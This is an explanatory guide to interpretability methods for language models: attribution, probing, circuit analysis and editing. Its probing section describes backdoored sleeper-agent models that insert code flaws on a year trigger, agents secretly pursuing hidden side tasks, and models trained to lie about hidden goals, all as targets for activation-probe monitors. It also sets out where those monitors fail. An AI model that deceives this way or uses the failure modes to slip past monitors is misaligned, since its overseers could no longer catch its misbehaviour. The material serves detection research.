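# How to choose an interpretability method for probing or editing a neural network

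## What can be examined inside a neural network, and what kinds of method are there?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network performs well on its training data. Developers write this procedure, but they don't set the weights by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

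Black-box methods use only a network's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read or change the numbers inside it. Most recent white-box work is on transformer language models, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single short prompt is enough to introduce the parts of a transformer.

### One prompt through a transformer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they recorded a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" as the next word.

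The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are nine, because "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. From that point on, every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each layer adds two contributions to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*,

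$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of transformed copies of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, then adds the result to the residual stream. One pair of weight matrices determines how much each position contributes to the average, and another pair determines what information the head moves. Because a head can't draw on later positions, "le" is the first position in the example where the landmark's whole name is available.

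The MLP works on each position separately, and its intermediate values are the neurons. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron has an input vector that sets what it responds to and an output vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its response.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position ("of") by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Because every component contributes by addition, the logit for "Seattle" is a sum of terms, one for each head and MLP block plus one for the original token vector. Analysts usually leave a rescaling step, layer normalization, out of this account. A researcher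 can therefore measure how much any one component contributed directly to the answer.

Activations are all the values the model computes while processing an input, including residual stream vectors, attention proportions and neuron responses. Switching to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the activations but not the weights. The distinction matters most when a researcher wants to change something, because overwriting an activation affects one run, while altering a weight affects every later input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where the model recalls a fact, they used causal tracing, which restores selected activations after noise has garbled the subject's name. They then rewrote one weight matrix to associate the Space Needle with Paris.

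Methods also differ in their unit of analysis, the internal object they work on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the residual stream. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many studies instead use features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

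### The main families of method

The families differ first of all in the question that they address.

| Family | Question | Likely result for "The Space Needle is in the city of" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input mattered? | A score for each of the nine tokens, probably highest for the pieces of the landmark's name |
| Probing | What information is present? | An estimate of the landmark's latitude and longitude, computed from the activations at "le" |
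| Circuit analysis | How does the network compute the answer? | A diagram of the heads and MLP layers that lead from the name to "Seattle" |
| Steering and editing | What happens if the inside changes? | A different completion, such as "Paris" |

The simplest attribution method deletes one token at a time and records how far the probability of "Seattle" falls. This needs only the model's output probabilities. Gradient methods calculate how steeply the score for "Seattle" responds to small changes in each token's vector, and they need access to the weights. Hase and colleagues did something close to attribution when they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", after which the probability of "Seattle" dropped from 0.923 to 0.001. The name clearly mattered, but the drop gives no hint of where in the network the city comes from. (In "feature attribution" the word "feature" means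 a part of the input. Elsewhere in the field it usually means something that the network represents internally.)

To build a probe, a researcher collects a network's activations on many inputs with a known property and fits a small model to predict that property from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 language models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict the places' coordinates from it. On places not used for fitting, the regression explained about 91% of the variance in coordinates for the largest model and 88% for the smallest.

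Circuit analysis looks for a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 factual prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They blocked the final position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time, and measured the damage. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and the effect came at earlier layers. Further interventions filled in a three-step account:

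1. Early MLP layers load the vector at the subject's last token with many associated attributes.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

They observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies other heads that contribute, called "relation heads", which draw on the relation words and raise the scores of many answers that fit them, whatever the subject is. On the example prompt, these heads would raise the scores of city names in general, which would explain why wrong cities also score highly.

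Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Weight editing makes a lasting change, so the tests for it are stricter. An edit to a fact about the Space Needle, for example, should hold when the prompt is reworded and should not change what the model says about other landmarks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly distinguishes methods that locate the source of a behaviour from methods that change it. Locating the source may not show where to make the change. For stored facts, Hase and colleagues found almost no correlation between where causal tracing located a fact and where an edit to it worked best.

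### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from the activations, but the model may not represent that property itself. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that represents only which country a place is in. A probe could still weight each country signal by that country's latitude and put every place near the middle of its country. The probe would then be supplying the geography. To check for this, they left whole countries out of the data used to fit the probe. For the largest model, the error on those countries more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, though the probe still placed them in roughly the right direction. They called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own.

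A model may represent a map without using it to produce an answer. Testing whether it uses the map requires an intervention, in which the researcher overwrites an internal value, reruns the network on the same input and compares the outputs. Since nothing else has changed, any difference is due to the overwritten value. Two common forms of intervention are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces a value with the one computed on a different input.

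Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what probes can decode from a network with what the network uses, on a task where the right computation is known. They trained very small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each position, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014.

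This result is about as clear as such a result can be, but it does not show that depth is irrelevant. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation instead, they found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where attention goes. A finding that a direction is unused therefore applies only to the place where the researcher intervened. The models also had only two layers, with one head each.

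In a full-sized language model the separation is less complete. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that detects whether a statement is true and broke its direction down into SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the 16 features that the probe weighted most heavily, only two were also among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Across lists of several lengths, ablating the features that appeared on both lists flipped the answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and ablating random ones in 1%. On data that had not been used to choose the features, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The gap between the first two groups was much smaller on these data, so some features that had seemed to matter only to the probe did affect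 the model's behaviour.

A position in a network can also affect the output even when a probe recovers little information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers trained to count objects, patching some middle-layer positions changed the predicted count although probes recovered little count information there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from positions that no longer affected the prediction. Interventions alone would have identified the influential positions but not the information they carried, which is a reason to use the two kinds of method together.

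Interventions can also mislead. A large enough disturbance will change any model's output by breaking the model, so Tiwari and colleagues counted a flipped answer only if the model still produced a valid "True" or "False". An ablation may also have no effect because another part of the network does the same job. Barez and colleagues still make intervention part of their definition of "mechanistic" work. A probe alone does not qualify, but it can if the researcher also manipulates the direction it found and observes the effect.

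### Separate origins

People have looked inside neural networks since at least the 1980s, but today's families of methods developed in communities that had little contact. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this split in *Mechanistic?*. In computer vision, the dominant method was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classification. Language researchers sometimes used saliency maps, but from about 2016 they relied more on probes, attention patterns and the study of individual neurons. In 2018 they founded a workshop for this work, BlackboxNLP. The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, used it to distinguish the analysis of circuits in vision models from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly doubted. Olah's group moved on to language models in 2021, after several members had joined the AI company Anthropic. Many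 newcomers then arrived from outside language research, drawn by concern about the risks of advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums.

Language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. For example, an influential 2022 guide credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing is now often counted as a mechanistic method, although it is older than the mechanistic movement. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic", one of which describes the researchers' community rather than their methods.

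Each community also developed its own standard for a good result. Critics of saliency maps checked whether a map changes when the model's weights do. Critics of probing asked for baselines, because some probes appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Circuit researchers test whether the components they picked out can reproduce the full model's performance on a task. This is one way to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. A method can pass its own community's test without anyone having applied the other communities' tests to it.

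## When is a probe the right tool?

Building a probe requires only labelled examples and access to a network's activations. Barez and colleagues rank probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Some researchers use them to study what a network represents, and others use them to monitor a deployed model. A probe that works well as a monitor may still be poor evidence about how the network works.

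### How to build a probe

Anthropic published an unusually small example in 2024. Its researchers had trained language models called sleeper agents, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then built a probe to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model was about to insert a flaw. The steps are the same for most probes:

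1. Choose a property with a clear label. Here it was whether the model would misbehave on a given prompt.
2. Collect text with and without the property, or something close to it. The researchers used just two texts, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" received the answer "no" or "yes". Neither mentioned years or code.
3. Run the text through the network and save the activations at one layer and token position. They saved the residual stream at the last token, halfway up the model.
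4. Fit a classifier to the saved activations. They subtracted the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no" and used the difference as a direction.
5. Score new inputs, including kinds that were absent from the fitting data. They projected the activations for coding questions and ordinary questions, with each year, onto the direction.

More often, researchers fit a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

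where $h$ is the saved activation vector, $w$ holds one weight for each of its dimensions, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise $-\sum_i [y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)]$ over the labelled examples, where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The difference-of-means method skips this optimisation and sets

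$$w = \bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_0$$

the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. This is safer when examples are few. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so logistic regression can nearly always find some direction that separates a handful of examples, often by accident. The input can also be the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations.

Anthropic's two-text probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agents. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The same method showed no separation on a model without the sleeper training, as expected. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3% on the sleeper agents. The coming misbehaviour was one of the largest differences between their activations on coding questions, and many directions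 captured it. The researchers suspected that the training used to plant the behaviour had made it so prominent. They left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

With longer texts, the researcher must also decide how to combine the scores of many tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six methods. They used probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could lead to serious harm. They chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. Averages over all the tokens, weighted or not, did best, while probes on the last token alone did consistently badly.

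### What high accuracy does not show

If activations preserve the input, a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from them, whether or not the network represents the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of an older, non-transformer design. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. These tags mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

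$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points, but it predicted meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probes used this.

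A control task measures only the shortcut it imitates. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible model for the control only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, which penalises a probe for its complexity as well as its errors. Researchers still use control tasks, but they design them around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching a state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states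 at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

Selectivity does not show whether the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the property from the activations and watching for a change in behaviour. For a single probe direction $w$, the removal is

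$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which deletes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$. (Concept erasure, an editing technique, uses the same kind of projection.) Other directions usually still carry the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

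"Amnesic Probing" studied six properties in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's word prediction. Linear probes could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions from BERT's representations cut it only to 89.7%.

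The phrase result came from a test in which BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When the words were masked, as they are in BERT's training, removing the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little. Large removals are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations required removing 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of that damage had little to do with grammar.

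### Probes as monitors

For a monitor, whether the model uses the information matters less, as long as the alarms are right. The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation, which takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of text classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model itself. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and McKenzie and colleagues estimated that theirs needed about a millionth of the computation of comparable language-model monitors.

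The saving is smaller in deployment, because scoring takes time. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on Beam-501B, a large model from Reflection AI, and released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%.

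Probes have also caught up in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them mostly on real ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on the model. Alfano and colleagues trained probes on more than a million labelled short chunks of long AI agent sessions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. They trained probes on up to 152,980 of them, then used the probes to detect agents secretly working on a side task.

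| Study | What was measured | Probe | Model reading only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations found, at 1% false alarms | 43% | 55% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted error on cyberattack prompts (lower is better) | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Harmful chunks found, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
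| Hollinsworth and colleagues | AUROC for steps towards a hidden side task | 98.7% | 97.7% |

In the comparison with the widest gap in the table, Alfano and colleagues trained their probe for one kind of misuse, while the text monitor, Kimi K3, was a general-purpose model working from a prompt. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from its training data rather than the activations. On single requests outside agent sessions, text classifiers did better when few false alarms were allowed. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3, which scored each session as a whole, flagged 0.03%.

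The gap in the last row is small, but the practical difference is larger. With false alarms held at 1% and Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues found 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than the text monitor, Kimi K3, which had no access to the agent's written reasoning. Simple probes were often enough, since linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the best design on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3 as the agent, where linear probes scored 0.89 and probes that combined many layers and tokens scored 0.98.

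Probes have their clearest advantage when the text alone can't answer the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, although the transcripts had the same structure. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 90.8%. A much simpler method did as well, with a median of 91.3%: asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

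### When the data change

Most probe failures appear only on data unlike the training set. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they missed most of the prompts in new malicious datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B missed every prompt in the HarmBench dataset.

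The probes had learned the wording of the prompts. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracy mostly above 95%. The researchers then made malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly. Paraphrasing the harmless versions brought accuracy back up to 83% to 100%. Each probe's training data came from one malicious and one harmless dataset, so the study is better evidence against narrow training data than against probes in general. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-counting classifier in advance to discard training examples whose labels could be predicted from a few words.

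Probes can also fail on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of the attacks because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. The probe they selected missed 3.03%. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It did worse when a language model had rewritten the attacks as stories, missing 42%, compared with 21% for a text classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

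A more complex probe may not keep its advantage on new data. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) compares ways to detect answers that bias language models used as judges. During development, a set of decision trees scored 0.926 AUROC and a linear classifier scored 0.883, but the trees lost most of that lead on other domains. Both did better than a small language model that read only the answers.

In lie detection, the labels may also be wrong. A model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. They tested two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of a model's answers. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracies were 0.81 to 0.85 (balanced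 accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers). On the models trained to lie, they were 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of these models and added one of their own. They obtained AUROCs above 90% on five of the eight, though AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, not whether a threshold carries over to new data. Their own model promoted a fictional company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly when the prompt described a business customer (99.7%), but much less well when the prompt described a free user (75%), to whom the model did not promote the company. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. A probe's result applies to the activations in one conversation and may not hold for the model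 in general.

A probe's threshold can be wrong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reported in 2025 that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a bug in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they fixed it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that these probes partly respond to text that is merely about deception. It also describes the black-to-white boost, which measures how much a monitor improves when it receives the probe's scores as well as the text.

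### False alarms when the target is rare

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, and that a probe catches 99% of misuse with 1% false alarms. Out of a million conversations, 100 involve misuse, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 in 100. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

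where $\pi$ is the proportion of cases that are positive, $r$ is the proportion of positives that the probe catches and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be right in this example, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.01%. At the stricter of their two settings, Alfano and colleagues measured 0.09% on harmless coding sessions. With misuse at 1 in 10,000, about nine alarms in ten would still be wrong even if the probe missed nothing.

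Developers therefore tend to use a probe as a first filter. If a second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes checked the 10,098 alarms, it would keep 98 of the correct ones and about 100 of the false ones. Roughly half of the remaining alarms would then be correct. Real classifiers share some of their mistakes, but McKenzie and colleagues still found that a probe combined with a weaker text classifier beat either alone.

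*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system in production at Anthropic. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system refuses 0.05% of production queries. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped.

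### When to choose one

A probe is the best choice when the researcher already knows which property to look for, can label it reliably and needs to check every input using little compute. Screening a large volume of traffic is a good use, provided that flagged inputs get a further check before any refusal. Training examples from the setting where the probe will run are especially valuable. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe noticeably by adding 32 such examples to its synthetic training data. The design of the probe matters more than the choice of training run. Choosing the best of 100 training runs typically lowered the error of Kramár and colleagues' probes by 0.003, while the best design beat a plain linear probe by 0.039.

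Probe accuracy is misleading when it is treated as evidence of the model's mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. They also warn that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple. Results are equally unreliable when the property correlates with wording in the training data, or when nobody can establish the true label, as with a model's beliefs. A probe can only detect properties that someone has labeled.

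## When is feature attribution enough?

Feature attribution scores the parts of a single input and, unlike probing, needs no labelled examples. The simplest method, deleting one token at a time, gives misleading scores when parts of the input are redundant. If a prompt mentions Seattle twice, deleting either mention may not change the output, so both would score zero. The methods below divide credit more carefully.

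### Three ways to calculate the scores

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which an output $f$ changes when the input $x_i$ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input's value:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly what that input adds to the output. In a neural network, the gradient only describes how the output changes near the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ scores zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

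Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and ends at the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores obey a rule called completeness, which says that they sum to the change in output between baseline and input:

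$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Using 20 to 300 points along the path usually brings the sum within 5% of the right total, and researchers can check this for every prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues needed up to 1,000 points for a translation model.

Take $f(x, y) = xy$ at the point $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. These scores sum to 12, twice the output. For integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and the scores are

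$$2\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$$

which sum to 6.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. The inputs join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order. In the example, the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present, so whichever arrives second gets all 6, and each averages 3. In general,

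$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of Shapley values for machine learning. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores account for the full output, absent inputs score zero, and an input's score never falls if a change to the model raises that input's contribution or leaves it the same.

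Calculating the scores exactly requires running the model on every subset of the inputs, which takes 512 runs for the nine-token Space Needle prompt and more than $10^{30}$ for a 100-token prompt. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP is still demanding on long texts.

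Two complete attribution methods can still disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

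### The choices behind a score

A researcher first has to choose which output to explain, such as the logit for "Seattle" or its probability. The logit is the model's score for that word alone. The probability also depends on the scores of all the other words, so an input token can raise it merely by lowering the score for "Portland".

The researcher next chooses what counts as a part of the input, such as a token, a word, a sentence, a pixel or a patch of an image. A token's vector contains thousands of numbers, each with its own gradient, so the researcher has to combine these gradients into one score per token.

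The choice of baseline is the hardest to justify. Moving it from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ in the worked example makes $y$ look more important than $x$:

| Method | Baseline | Score for $x$ | Score for $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
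| Shapley values | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals its baseline. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels score zero even if the network recognises an object by its black parts. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline. They concede that this isn't a valid input to a language network, but argue that it is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word because unimportant words tend to have short vectors.

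SHAP avoids a single baseline by averaging over the values that the missing inputs might have taken. Ideally the average depends on the remaining inputs, so a gap after "Space" would mostly be filled with words that follow "Space" in real text. That is hard to estimate, so a common shortcut fills the gap as if the inputs were independent. The two averages agree only when the inputs are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out, and words in a text never are.

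### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

A picture can look like a good explanation without containing any information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like some saliency maps. They then replaced the trained weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones, block by block from the output backwards. A map that explains the trained network should change when its weights are replaced.

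When parts of the network were randomized, maps based on the plain gradient changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, stayed the same however much of the network was random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize individual examples. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

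Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. The correlation between the signed scores, however, fell to zero almost immediately.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier workshop version of the study. That version compared scores without their signs and included the black pixels that make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. These pixels score zero in any network when the baseline is black. Leaving them out lowered the correlation from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the image by random numbers would produce. Keeping the signs lowered it to 0, even with the black pixels included. The two sides therefore largely agree that the signed scores from integrated gradients depend on the weights, but that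 a heatmap without signs can hide this.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the test images were too easy. When a picture contains one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to that object, and similar maps would then be correct. They placed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects in the untrained network but only the espresso in the trained one.

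Bad maps can also score well on the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random maps score close to the best possible, because two random maps never resemble each other. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. In their experiments, guided backpropagation was substantially better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients at predicting how covering parts of an image would affect the network's output. An unchanged map is a reason to investigate a method, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

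### Shifted inputs

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) compares two digit classifiers that make identical predictions. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes values from −1 to 0, with constants in its first layer that cancel the shift. Any difference between their explanations therefore comes from the attribution method.

The plain gradient gave identical maps, but gradient times input did not. The worked example shows the same effect. Setting $u = x + 1$ and $v = y + 1$ gives $(u-1)(v-1)$, which is the same function with shifted inputs. The point $(2, 3)$ becomes $(3, 4)$ and the output is still 6, but gradient times input now gives 9 and 8 instead of 6 and 6.

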